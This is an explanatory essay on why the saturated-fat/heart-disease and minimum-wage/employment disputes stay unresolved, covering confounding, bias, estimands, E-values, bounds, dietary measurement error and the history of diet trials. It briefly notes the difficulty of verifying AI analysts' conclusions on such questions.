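# Scientific questions that stay contested for decades despite abundant evidence

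## Two long disputes and the ideas needed to follow them

A long-contested scientific question is a question of fact on which competent specialists still disagree after decades of research and a great deal of data. Two examples are whether saturated fat causes heart disease and whether minimum wages cause low-paid workers to lose their jobs. Both are about the effects of something people or governments do, so evidence can in principle answer them.

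A contested question differs from one that nobody has studied, such as the forty-year effects of a sweetener that went on sale last year. Specialists disagree about an unstudied question, or decline to guess, because they lack data. A contested question also differs from a settled finding that part of the public rejects. Some people still doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, but researchers in the field do not disagree about it.

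Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a dispute is real. Jackson (2014) said in a conference talk, *Saturated Fat Still Causes Coronary Heart Disease*, that the controversy over saturated fat had no basis and that the overwhelming majority of experts remained convinced of the harm. Mansfeldt, Abodi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease*, examined 32 earlier reviews and concluded that they do not demonstrate a consistent association between saturated fat and heart disease. Most of the thirteen authors work in university departments of nutrition or medicine, and they published in a journal of the field, so the disagreement is among scientists. The majority may still be right, since a question can be contested even when one side has more supporters or better evidence.

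### Saturated fat and heart disease

Saturated fats are plentiful in butter, cheese, meat and coconut oil. The diet-heart hypothesis is that eating them raises cholesterol in the blood, especially LDL cholesterol, the part that low-density lipoprotein particles carry. According to the hypothesis, cholesterol then builds up in the artery walls, and the diseased arteries lead to heart attacks.

Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed the hypothesis in 1953. He had run feeding experiments on small groups of mostly institutionalized people, usually for about four weeks. On identical meals, some men had nearly twice the cholesterol of others, according to *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a critical account. But Mark Hegsted replicated the average result, that saturated fat raises cholesterol and unsaturated fat lowers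 it, according to the German review *Saturated fatty acids and cardiovascular risk*.

A person's cholesterol can change in four weeks, but heart disease takes far longer to develop. For evidence on heart disease, Keys relied on comparisons between populations, chiefly his Seven Countries Study of 12,763 men in Europe, the United States and Japan. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, another critical history, points out that the study recorded the diets of fewer than 5 percent of these men, about 500. In 1961 the American Heart Association nevertheless advised people who had survived heart attacks to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat, the kind common in vegetable oils. No randomized trial had yet tested whether this change lowered the risk for such patients, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, and some scientists were already warning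 against mistaking correlation for causation.

The US Dietary Guidelines have nonetheless told Americans to limit saturated fat since their first edition in 1980. Mansfeldt and colleagues list the current limits as 10 percent of daily calories in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 6 percent for the American Heart Association, while the European Food Safety Authority recommends eating as little as possible. The dispute today is mostly about whether cutting down on saturated fat prevents heart attacks.

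### Minimum wages and jobs

A minimum wage is the lowest hourly pay the law allows. Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912, covering women and minors, and economists soon began arguing about the effects. *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968* (Fishback and Seltzer, 2020) traces the argument through several rounds in which the themes hardly changed.

The argument that a minimum wage reduces employment starts from the premise that an employer keeps a worker only while the work brings in at least as much as the wage. If the law raises the wage above that amount, the employer lets the worker go. John Bates Clark warned of such dismissals in 1913, and George Stigler made the argument again in 1946. Their opponents answered that low-paid workers, with little bargaining power, often earned less than their work was worth, so employers could pay them more and still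 gain by keeping them. Economists now call this situation monopsony, in which an employer has the power to set wages because its workers have few other places to go. Under monopsony, a well-chosen minimum wage can raise both pay and employment. Stigler accepted this in theory but doubted that policymakers could reliably find the right wage for each occupation and firm. Theory alone therefore cannot determine whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment.

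The early data did not settle the dispute either. In July 1915 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published a careful, detailed study of Oregon's minimum wage by Marie Obenauer and Bertha von der Nienburg, who drew no strong conclusions, according to a post on Econlib (2018). In the 1940s Richard Lester asked southern business owners how they had responded to the minimum wage, and fewer than 10 percent mentioned reducing output. By 1960 Lester and John Peterson were criticizing each other nearly line by line over the same episodes. More than half of the comparisons showed a fall in hours or employment. Peterson thought this was enough to suggest that the laws reduced employment in low-wage industries, but Lester did not.

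For a while the question seemed settled. In a survey that Robert Whaples published in 1996, 87 percent of labor economists agreed that minimum wages increased unemployment among teenagers and the unskilled, but new studies had already begun to reopen the question. In 2015 a panel of leading academic economists considered whether raising the federal minimum from $7.25 to $15 by 2020 would substantially reduce the employment of low-wage workers. Fishback and Seltzer report that 26 percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 38 percent were uncertain. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because the 2015 question was about a very large increase. But some of the doubt concerned the existing research, and Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley wrote in a comment the Kent Clark Center published with the votes, "Empirical studies disagree on the sign of the effect."

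In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman used the minimum wage as an example of a dispute that evidence could in principle end, because both sides wanted the poor to earn a living wage and differed mainly in their predictions. Hundreds of studies later, the economist Richard McKenzie, a critic of minimum wages, wrote for the Cato Institute that Friedman had been far too optimistic.

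Both disputes continued in 2026. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* (Astrup, Abodi and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to drop the 10 percent limit on saturated fat, which the newest guidelines had just kept. *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) concluded that minimum wages reduce employment, while *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) estimated employment effects close to zero.

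### Causal effects and the studies that look for them

Both disputes are about causal effects. A causal effect is the difference between what happens under a treatment or policy and what would have happened without it. Suppose a town has 1,000 restaurant jobs when the minimum wage goes up, and 980 a year later. If a recession would have cut the number to 970 without the increase, the increase saved 10 jobs, even though the total fell by 20. Nobody can observe the 970, so every study of cause and effect has to estimate a number like it, and study designs differ in what they base the estimate on.

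In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. Researchers might assign each of 2,000 volunteers to cook with butter or sunflower oil by tossing a coin. Smokers, joggers and people with bad hearts then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The only systematic difference between the groups is the cooking fat, so the oil group shows what would have happened to the butter group if it had used oil instead.

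A cohort study records people's habits and follows them for years without changing them. Researchers ask the same 2,000 people what they already cook with and wait to see who falls ill. This is cheaper and can run for decades, but the people who chose butter may differ from the others in many other ways.

A natural experiment is an event that researchers treat as if it were an experiment. If one state raises its minimum wage and the state next door does not, economists can use the neighbor to estimate what would have happened without the increase. Friedman thought that social scientists must generally rely on such "experiments" that happen to occur. He said this evidence is much harder to interpret than evidence from a controlled experiment, so weeding out failed hypotheses is slow: "They are seldom downed for good and are always cropping up again."

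### Chance and bias

A hypothetical cohort study shows what can go wrong. Researchers follow 1,000 people who eat a lot of butter and 1,000 who eat little. In the butter group 500 people smoke, and in the other group 200 do. Butter has no effect on the heart in this example, and 10 percent of smokers and 4 percent of nonsmokers have a heart attack during the study. These rates give the following numbers of heart attacks.

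| | Heart attacks among smokers | Heart attacks among nonsmokers | Total per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much butter | 50 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 70 |
| Little butter | 20 of 200 | 32 of 800 | 52 |

The relative risk (RR) is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. Here it is 7.0 percent divided by 5.2 percent, or 1.35. Butter appears to raise the risk of a heart attack by 35 percent, although in this example it is harmless. This is due to confounding, which occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates or hides an association. In the example, butter eaters are more likely to smoke, perhaps because people who care little about their health do both, and smoking causes the heart attacks. Researchers who recorded smoking can compare butter eaters with other people separately among smokers and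 nonsmokers, and the difference disappears. They cannot do this for a factor they did not record.

Chance is a separate problem, because another 2,000 people would have had slightly different numbers of heart attacks. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of their 95 percent intervals would contain the relative risk in the population they sampled. For the butter study, the standard formula gives an interval from 0.95 to 1.91, which includes 1, so chance might explain the whole difference.

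If the researchers enlarge the study to 100,000 people in each group, with the same proportions of smokers, the relative risk is still 1.35, but the confidence interval narrows to between 1.30 and 1.39. Chance can no longer explain the result, but the result is as wrong as before. Bias is an error like this one, which pushes the estimate in the same direction however many people take part. Confounding is one source of bias, and faulty records of what people eat are another. More data reduces the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't reduce bias, which the confidence interval doesn't take into account.

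Astrup and colleagues cite pooled cohort data on 570,326 people, in which the relative risk of coronary disease for total saturated fat intake was 1.04, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.12. Allowing only for chance, the data are consistent with anything from a 2 percent lower risk to a 12 percent higher one. The interval does not account for bias, and specialists disagree about how far bias may have moved the estimate.

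The 1.04 comes from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies. Pooling usually narrows the interval, as a larger sample would. If the studies share a bias, the pooled result has it too.

### What exactly is the question?

Two researchers can also disagree because they have estimated different things. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate, including for whom, compared with what, and over what period. The question "Is saturated fat harmful?" does not specify an estimand because it omits the comparison. People who eat less saturated fat usually eat more of something else. Mansfeldt and colleagues specified the replacement in a pooled analysis of eleven cohorts, with 344,696 people. They report hazard ratios, which readers can treat here as relative risks. The ratio for coronary disease was 0.87 (interval 0.77 to 0.97) when polyunsaturated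 fat supplied 5 percent of calories in place of saturated fat, and 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) when carbohydrate did. In these cohorts, saturated fat looks worse than polyunsaturated fat and slightly better than carbohydrate.

The wage dispute has a similar difficulty. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing for each one percent change in another. If the minimum wage rises by 10 percent and teenage employment falls by 1 percent, the elasticity is −0.1. Whether that is a large effect depends on how many teenagers earn the minimum. If few do, a 1 percent fall in all teenage jobs is a large loss among those whose pay changed.

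Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, therefore divide by what happened to pay. The own-wage elasticity (OWE) is the percentage change in a group's employment for each one percent rise in that group's average wage caused by the minimum wage:

OWE = (% change in employment) ÷ (% change in average wage)

They give an example with two imaginary studies. The elasticity of jobs with respect to the minimum wage is −0.10 in a study of restaurants and −0.02 in a study of shops, so the restaurant effect looks five times as large. But each one percent increase in the minimum wage raised average pay by 0.5 percent in the restaurants and by only 0.1 percent in the shops, so the OWE is −0.20 in both.

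The measure also shows how job losses affect workers' total earnings. The median OWE in the 72 published studies that Dube and Zipperer collected is −0.13. At that value, a law that raises restaurant pay by 10 percent removes 1.3 percent of restaurant jobs, and the job losses cancel about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings. At −1, they cancel all of it. Dube and Zipperer call an effect small if the OWE is closer to zero than −0.4 and large if it is beyond −0.8, and they acknowledge that others may draw the lines elsewhere.

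Once the estimand is fixed, a researcher still has to choose the data, sample, variables, controls and statistical model. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. Dube ran 32 specifications on California's $20 wage for fast-food workers, and the estimated OWE ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

### Where AI comes in

AI agents called AI analysts can now take a dataset and a question, write and run the analysis code, and report a conclusion. Their users will want verification, which means checking a conclusion by a procedure that does not rely on trusting whoever produced it. When a question has a known answer, users can compare the AI's conclusion with that answer. Specialists do not agree on the answers about saturated fat and minimum wages, so it is unclear what users could check the AI's conclusions against.

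## Confounding: why more data of the same kind does not settle the question

In the butter example, the people who ate a lot of butter smoked two and a half times as often as the others. A much smaller difference between the groups can produce an association as large as those in the real cohort studies of saturated fat.

Suppose again that fat has no effect on the heart. Suppose also that smoking doubles the risk of a heart attack, and that 30 percent of the people who eat a lot of saturated fat smoke, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If a nonsmoker's risk is 1, the average risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 in the high-fat group and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 in the other. A researcher who does not know who smokes will therefore find a relative risk of 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08, even though the true value is 1.

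The next table shows the typical result for studies of three sizes. Half of the participants eat a lot of fat, and 5 percent of nonsmokers have a heart attack during the study.

| People in the study | Heart attacks, high-fat group | Heart attacks, other group | Relative risk (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 325 of 5,000 | 300 of 5,000 | 1.08 (0.93 to 1.26) |
| 100,000 | 3,250 of 50,000 | 3,000 of 50,000 | 1.08 (1.03 to 1.14) |
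| 1,000,000 | 32,500 of 500,000 | 30,000 of 500,000 | 1.08 (1.07 to 1.10) |

Suppose confounding biases a study's estimate, but the confidence interval from 10,000 people is wide enough to include the true value. With a million people, the same bias remains and the interval is about a tenth as wide, so it can exclude the true value and make the larger study more misleading.

Researchers can ask about smoking and adjust for it, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the answers. Suppose a third of the smokers in each group describe themselves as nonsmokers. Hidden smokers then make up 12.5 percent of the self-described nonsmokers in the high-fat group and 7.7 percent in the other, and the relative risk among self-described nonsmokers is still about 1.04. Epidemiologists call this remaining bias residual confounding.

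### The cohort results on saturated fat

Researchers have repeatedly pooled the diet cohorts as data accumulated. The table lists five of the meta-analyses that Mansfeldt and colleagues reviewed, with the relative risks of coronary disease for people who ate more saturated fat compared with people who ate less.

| Year | People in the meta-analysis | Relative risk (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
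| 2010 | 347,747 | 1.07 (0.96 to 1.19) |
| 2014 | 512,420 | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.07) |
| 2015 | 267,416 | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) |
| 2022 | 3,696,568 | 1.04 (0.98 to 1.12) |
| 2024 | 687,920 | 1.03 (0.99 to 1.08) |

Some of the totals overstate the data behind the estimate. The 2014 meta-analysis, *Association of dietary, circulating, and supplement fatty acids with coronary risk* (Chowdhury, Warnakula and colleagues, 2014), covers 32 cohorts, but only 20 of them, with 276,763 people, had results for total saturated fat. The 2022 review covers 112 publications, many of them about the same cohorts. It supplied evidence for the World Health Organization's 2023 guideline, *Saturated fatty acid and trans-fatty acid intake for adults and children*, which bases its coronary estimate on only 18 studies with 570,326 people. That estimate is a relative risk of 0.96 for people who ate less saturated fat, which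 corresponds to the 1.04 in the table for people who ate more.

Between 2010 and 2024 the interval narrowed by more than half, while the estimate stayed between 1.03 and 1.07. The five results draw on many of the same cohorts, so they do not confirm one another independently. Mansfeldt and colleagues did not measure this overlap but warn against treating each review as a separate body of evidence.

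The results behind these averages also differ widely between cohorts. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the relative risk was 0.86 in Honolulu and 2.77 in a British cohort with only 45 coronary deaths. The reviewers found somewhat more variation than chance would usually produce, and neither age, sex, study size nor length of follow-up explained it. The adjustments also varied, from none in a study of 512 men in Caerphilly, Wales, to more than twenty factors in the American Nurses' Health Study. Such choices can greatly change the result in a small cohort. In the Strong Heart Study, the participants under 60 who ate the most saturated fat had 5.17 times the coronary risk of those who ate the least (interval 1.60 to 16.4). When the researchers also adjusted for other fats, the ratio fell to 2.98 and the interval (0.66 to 13.6) included 1.

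Confounding can also make saturated fat look healthier than it is. Givens (2022), in *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*, describes the PURE study, which followed 135,335 people in 18 countries for a median of 7.4 years. Participants in the top fifth of saturated fat intake got about 13 percent of their calories from it, compared with about 3 percent in the bottom fifth. The top fifth had a 14 percent lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.86, interval 0.76 to 0.99). People who can afford meat and cheese can often also afford medical care, and Givens, who generally doubts the case against dairy fat, acknowledges that differences in wealth across the 18 countries may have confounded the study.

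### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Researchers can calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. The usual measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the relative risk of 1.07 in the 2010 meta-analysis, the E-value is 1.07 + √(1.07 × 0.07), or about 1.34. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were 1.34 times as common among people who eat a lot of saturated fat and also multiplied the risk of coronary disease by 1.34, but a factor weaker in both respects could not. For a relative risk of 10, roughly that of lung cancer in smokers, the E-value is 19.5.

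The E-value is the minimum strength a factor needs to explain a result, but a factor that exceeds it will not necessarily do so. In the smoking example, smoking is 1.5 times as common in the high-fat group and doubles the risk. A factor with associations this strong can produce a relative risk of up to 1.2, but smoking produces only 1.08 because most people in both groups do not smoke.

Researchers also compute an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations*, a study of HIV risk behaviors, explains that this second E-value is 1 when the interval already includes 1. All five intervals in the table of diet cohorts include 1, so chance could account for each association without any confounder.

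This does not show that saturated fat is harmless. A confounder of the same strength working in the opposite direction could reduce a true relative risk of 1.14 to 1.07. Coronary disease is so common that a 14 percent increase in risk would matter a great deal, and these cohorts cannot rule it out without an assumption about confounding.

### What the data show without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much researchers can learn from such data if they assume nothing about why people were exposed. His method applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as having a heart attack. In the example with smoking, half of the participants eat a lot of fat. Of that half, 6.5 percent have a heart attack, compared with 6.0 percent of the other half. The causal effect is the percentage who would have a heart attack if everyone ate a lot of fat, minus the percentage if everyone ate little.

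Half of the participants ate a lot of fat, and those among them who had heart attacks make up 3.25 percent of all participants. Nobody observed what a high-fat diet would have done to the other half. Without assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them might have had a heart attack on that diet. If everyone had eaten a lot of fat, between 3.25 and 53.25 percent of participants would therefore have had heart attacks. The same reasoning gives 3 to 53 percent if everyone had eaten little. The effect of eating a lot of fat rather than little could then be as low as 3.25 − 53 = −49.75 percentage points or as high as 53.25 − 3 = +50.25.

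This range is 100 percentage points wide. Before anyone collects data, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the cohort has halved the range. A larger cohort would measure the 6.5 and 6.0 percent more precisely, but the range would still be 100 points wide, because each person follows only one diet and their result on the other remains unknown. The range also always includes zero, so without assumptions the data cannot show whether fat does harm or good.

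Researchers get a narrower range by adding assumptions.

| Assumption | Possible effect of a high-fat diet, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −49.75 to +50.25 |
| A high-fat diet never prevents a heart attack | 0 to +50.25 |
| On the same diet, people who choose a lot of fat would have at least as many heart attacks as the others | −49.75 to +0.5 |
| Both of the above | 0 to +0.5 |
| On the same diet, both groups would have equally many heart attacks | +0.5 |

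The last assumption gives a single estimate, as cohort studies usually do after adjusting for the recorded factors. Here the estimate is wrong because the high-fat group smokes more. The two weaker assumptions together give a range that includes the true effect, which is zero.

Specialists can dispute every assumption in the table. Someone who thinks starch and sugar are worse for the heart than butter will not accept that a high-fat diet never prevents a heart attack. The assumption that high-fat eaters are less healthy to begin with is plausible in a country where people hear that butter is bad for them. In the PURE study, high-fat eaters may have been healthier to begin with, if they were richer. The cohort data cannot settle these disagreements, because the disagreements are about what would have happened to people on diets they did not follow.

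### Errors in recorded diets

Cohort researchers mostly learn what people eat by asking them. In 13 of the 16 coronary cohorts in the 2010 meta-analysis, they asked only at the start, and in four cohorts they asked about only a single day. Follow-up lasted up to 23 years.

To validate a food questionnaire, researchers have some participants keep a detailed food diary as well, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none. In the cohorts of the 2010 meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.75 for American health professionals, 0.70 for Finnish smokers, 0.68 for American nurses, 0.50 in the Swedish city of Malmö and 0.34 in a British survey whose questionnaire had only 30 items.

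Random errors put some people who eat a lot of fat in the low-fat group and some who eat little in the high-fat group, so the two groups become more alike. If the diary is accurate, the observed relative risk between the top and bottom thirds is roughly the true one raised to the power of the correlation between questionnaire and diary. A true relative risk of 1.20 would appear as 1.14 with the Finnish questionnaire (1.20 to the power of 0.70) and as 1.06 with the British one. Giving the British questionnaire to a million people would make the estimate very precise, but it would still be 1.06 instead of 1.20.

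Diaries contain errors too, and someone who forgets snacks in the questionnaire may also leave them out of the diary. The questionnaire's correlation with what people really eat is then lower than the validation study suggests. Some errors are also systematic. Overweight people, for example, are especially likely to underreport what they eat, and such errors can bias the estimate in either direction. Chowdhury and colleagues thought errors in self-reports might partly explain why they found so little association, though they added that questionnaires measure saturated fat reasonably well.

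Measuring fatty acids in blood or body tissue does not rely on people remembering what they ate. WHO reports that people with less saturated fat in their tissues had significantly less coronary disease, while studies of self-reported intake found no significant difference. However, the body also makes saturated fat, partly from carbohydrate and alcohol, so a high level in the blood does not necessarily mean that a person ate a lot of it. Chowdhury and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the saturated fat people ate and the amount in their blood. For blood levels, they found a relative risk of coronary disease of 1.06, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.30. WHO left the tissue measurements out of the formal evidence for its recommendations.

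### Compared with what?

Cohort researchers usually hold total calories constant in their statistical models, so eating less saturated fat always means eating more of something else. The other nutrients in the model determine what that something else is. If a model includes every source of calories except carbohydrate, the estimate for saturated fat is the effect of eating it in place of carbohydrate. If the model leaves out polyunsaturated fat instead, the comparison is with polyunsaturated fat. If it includes no other nutrients, the comparison is with whatever mixture people in that cohort ate in place of saturated fat.

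Opposite effects can cancel when a mixture of nutrients replaces saturated fat. In the 2009 pooled analysis of eleven cohorts, the hazard ratio was 0.87 when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat and 1.07 when carbohydrate did. Suppose that people who avoid saturated fat get a third of the replacement calories from polyunsaturated fat and two-thirds from carbohydrate. The combined hazard ratio is then almost exactly 1.00, and a cohort study that ignores what replaced the saturated fat will find no association. WHO makes a similar argument about the weak overall association, noting that studies often find no apparent effect when the replacement is unknown or is mostly refined carbohydrate.

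The table compares the 2009 analysis with the 2022 review, using figures listed by Mansfeldt and colleagues. Each figure is the ratio for coronary disease when the named nutrient replaces 5 percent of calories from saturated fat.

| Replacement | 2009 analysis | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Polyunsaturated fat | 0.87 (0.77 to 0.97) | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.98) |
| Carbohydrate | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
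| Monounsaturated fat | 1.19 (1.00 to 1.42) | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.21) |
| Plant protein | not reported | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |
| Animal protein | not reported | 1.31 (1.14 to 1.50) |

The result for polyunsaturated fat is nearly the same in both, but the apparent harm from carbohydrate is gone in the later review. Part of the reason may be that "carbohydrate" covers both sugar and whole grains. Monounsaturated fat is also a mixed category, since it comes from both olive oil and meat. In the 2022 review, the ratio was 0.83 for monounsaturated fat from plants and 1.06 for that from animals.

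The word "replacement" is somewhat misleading, because participants did not have to replace anything; the statistical model compares people who already ate different diets. People who cook with sunflower oil may differ from those who cook with butter in income, exercise or smoking, so confounding remains possible. The E-value is 1.56 for the hazard ratio of 0.87, calculated from its inverse, and 1.21 for the confidence limit closer to 1. To explain away this association, a hidden confounder would have to be only slightly stronger than one that could explain away the overall association.

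Mansfeldt and colleagues also point out that a lower risk after such a replacement could mean either that saturated fat is harmful or that polyunsaturated fat is protective whatever it replaces. Both interpretations support advice to eat more polyunsaturated fat, but only the first supports a general limit on saturated fat.

### Adjusting for blood cholesterol

Adjusting for more factors does not always bring an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose the diet-heart hypothesis is right and saturated fat does all its harm by raising cholesterol. Among people with the same cholesterol level, those who eat a lot of saturated fat would then have the same risk as those who eat little. A researcher who adjusts for cholesterol would find a relative risk of 1, even though saturated fat causes heart attacks.

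The 2010 reviewers used the most fully adjusted estimates wherever possible, and in six of their 16 coronary cohorts the researchers had adjusted for cholesterol or other blood fats. Chowdhury and colleagues chose estimates without this adjustment, because diet may affect disease through blood fats. If the adjustment had hidden a large effect, their relative risk should have been higher than the 2010 reviewers' 1.07, but it was 1.03. The comparison is rough, since the two meta-analyses covered different cohorts. Givens also describes a meta-analysis of deaths in which adjusting for fat intake and blood fats left the associations unchanged. So the adjustment is probably not the main reason the cohorts show so little association.

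Researchers also have a reason to adjust for cholesterol. Doctors advise patients with high cholesterol to cut down on butter and fatty meat. Patients who follow the advice have a high risk of heart disease and a low intake of saturated fat, which makes saturated fat look safer than it is. In their case cholesterol is a confounder, because it influenced both their diet and their risk. Researchers cannot tell from a single blood test at the start of a study whether a person's cholesterol level resulted from their diet or led them to change it. They would need repeated measurements of both diet and cholesterol, and most of these cohorts recorded diet only once.

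### The case for cohort studies

Despite these problems, cohort studies provide evidence that is hard to get any other way. Heart disease develops over decades. In the reviews that Mansfeldt and colleagues collected, the observational studies lasted up to 32 years and the randomized trials at most 9.3 years. Cohorts also include far more people than trials, and they record heart attacks and deaths as well as cholesterol levels.

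Defenders of the cohort studies also cite other kinds of evidence. *Dietary fats and coronary heart disease* (2012) argues that feeding experiments, the few randomized trials and the large cohorts all indicate that the type of fat matters, while the total amount does not. Smoking cannot confound a feeding experiment in which the researchers choose the meals, but such an experiment measures only cholesterol and similar markers. A cohort study measures heart attacks but is open to confounding. Agreement between the two is a better reason for confidence than a larger cohort answering the same questionnaire, because a single error is less likely to explain it.

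On saturated fat, cohorts and trials agree better when both estimate the effect of the same replacement. For eating less saturated fat with no specified replacement, WHO lists a relative risk of coronary disease of 0.83 (0.68 to 1.01) in trials and 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) in cohorts. *Effects on Coronary Heart Disease of Increasing Polyunsaturated Fat* (Mozaffarian, Micha and Wallace, 2010) pooled trials that replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat and found a relative risk of 0.90 (0.83 to 0.97) for each 5 percent of calories, close to the 0.87 and 0.89 from the cohorts.

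This is only one comparison, and the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference in agreement. Cohorts have also badly misled researchers on other questions, including whether hormone therapy after menopause protects the heart. The trial result is in dispute. Mansfeldt and colleagues note that some of the trials behind the 0.90 were not truly randomized. They also list a 2016 review of five trials of the same replacement, in which the hazard ratio for coronary death was 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.54).

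## Diet trials: why the decisive experiment was never run

A randomized trial avoids the confounding that affects cohort studies. But it has to be very large to show whether eating less saturated fat prevents heart attacks, because most middle-aged people will not have a heart attack in the next five years whatever they eat, and the diet's effect is probably modest.

### How many people a trial needs

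Suppose 5 percent of people on their usual diet have a heart attack within five years, and a diet low in saturated fat reduces this to 4.5 percent, a relative risk of 0.90. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

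where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With risks of 0.05 and 0.045, n is about 28,400. Researchers would then expect 1,420 heart attacks in one group and 1,278 in the other. The difference of 142 is 2.8 times the standard deviation due to chance, which is about 51.

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If participants follow the diet so loosely that their risk falls only to 4.75 percent, each group needs about 116,500 people.

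| Five-year risk on the usual diet | Reduction in risk | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 2,800 |
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 6,700 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 28,400 |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 116,500 |
| 2.5 percent | 10 percent | 58,200 |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 6,000 |

A diet trial can use fewer participants if it recruits heart patients, whose risk is high, or takes place in an institution, where researchers control the food. Researchers tried both approaches, but they first considered a trial in the general population.

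### The National Diet-Heart Study

In 1960 a group of American scientists began planning such a trial. They first ran a two-year feasibility study, which Brown and Page (1968) summarized in *Highlights of the recent national diet-heart study*. It included about 2,000 healthy men aged 45 to 54 in five cities and 400 patients in a state mental hospital in Faribault, Minnesota. Manufacturers made hamburger, frankfurters, dairy products and margarine in versions that looked and tasted alike but contained different fats. Only the managers of the local food centers knew which version each man received, and after a year neither the men nor the staff could guess.

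Cholesterol fell by 12 to 13 percent on the two experimental diets in the cities and by 15 to 17 percent in the hospital, compared with 3 percent on the control diet. Keeping the city men on the diets was harder. About a quarter followed them very well and a quarter poorly, and 41 percent of those who finished the first year declined a second. Their reasons included uncooperative wives, the quality of the food and interference with business and social life.

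The investigators recommended a full trial with about 60,000 men from 20 large cities. They assumed that 1 percent of the control group would develop coronary disease each year, or about 5 percent in five years, as in the first example above. The volunteers in the feasibility study were healthier than assumed. A third of them smoked, compared with more than half of men in general, and only 0.5 percent had a heart attack each year. At that rate, a trial of a 10 percent reduction would need about 116,000 men in total. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only 11 heart attacks.

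Time's *To Save the Heart* reported that Irvine Page, who chaired the study's executive committee, wanted to keep at least 40,000 men on a special diet for ten years, which would cost at least $100 million. By 1975 the estimated cost of a trial in the general population, with 50,000 to 100,000 participants, had reached $1 billion, according to CrossFit's *Prevention of Heart Disease*, a summary of an article by the journalist Gina Kolata.

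The National Heart Institute, the federal agency that would have paid, never funded the full trial. Blackburn (2020) explains in *The national cooperative trial on multifactorial prevention of first heart attacks* that the investigators had expected officials to hesitate over such a "massive and risky undertaking", so they had proposed an alternative that would change several risk factors at once. After years of expert committees, the institute chose this approach and designed its own trial, the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial.

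The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial enrolled 12,866 high-risk men and offered half of them help with smoking, blood pressure and diet. After about seven years, 17.9 per 1,000 of the men offered help had died of coronary disease, compared with 19.3 per 1,000 of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear benefit would not have shown whether saturated fat mattered, because the men offered help also changed their smoking and took blood pressure drugs.

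### Trials in institutions

The Faribault patients attended 96 percent of their meals and had little other food. Ivan Frantz, who had led the work there, and Ancel Keys then tested a similar diet in the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which ran in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home from 1968 to 1973. *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues, 2016) calls it by far the largest randomized trial of replacing saturated fat with vegetable oil.

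The 9,423 participants were 20 to 97 years old. For one group, the kitchens cooked with corn oil, used soft corn-oil margarine, and added corn oil to lean beef, milk and cheese. This cut saturated fat from 18.5 to 9.2 percent of calories and raised linoleic acid, the main polyunsaturated fat in corn oil, from about 3.4 to 13.2 percent. The control group kept eating animal fat, ordinary margarine and shortening. Everyone stood in the same line and received a tray by code number, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group.

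Among the 2,355 patients with cholesterol records who stayed at least a year, cholesterol fell by 31 mg/dL on the corn-oil diet and by 5 mg/dL on the control diet. But the corn-oil group did not have fewer deaths. Frantz did not publish the main results until *Test of effect of lipid lowering by diet on cardiovascular risk* (1989), which reported no difference in cardiovascular events, cardiovascular deaths or total deaths, though some younger age groups tended to do better on corn oil. Ramsden's team later recovered data from old magnetic tapes and found a 1981 master's thesis by Steven Broste with survival curves for the whole trial. The curves show no benefit in any subgroup and suggest extra deaths on corn oil among patients aged 65 or older. Without the complete raw data, the team could not test whether chance explained those extra deaths.

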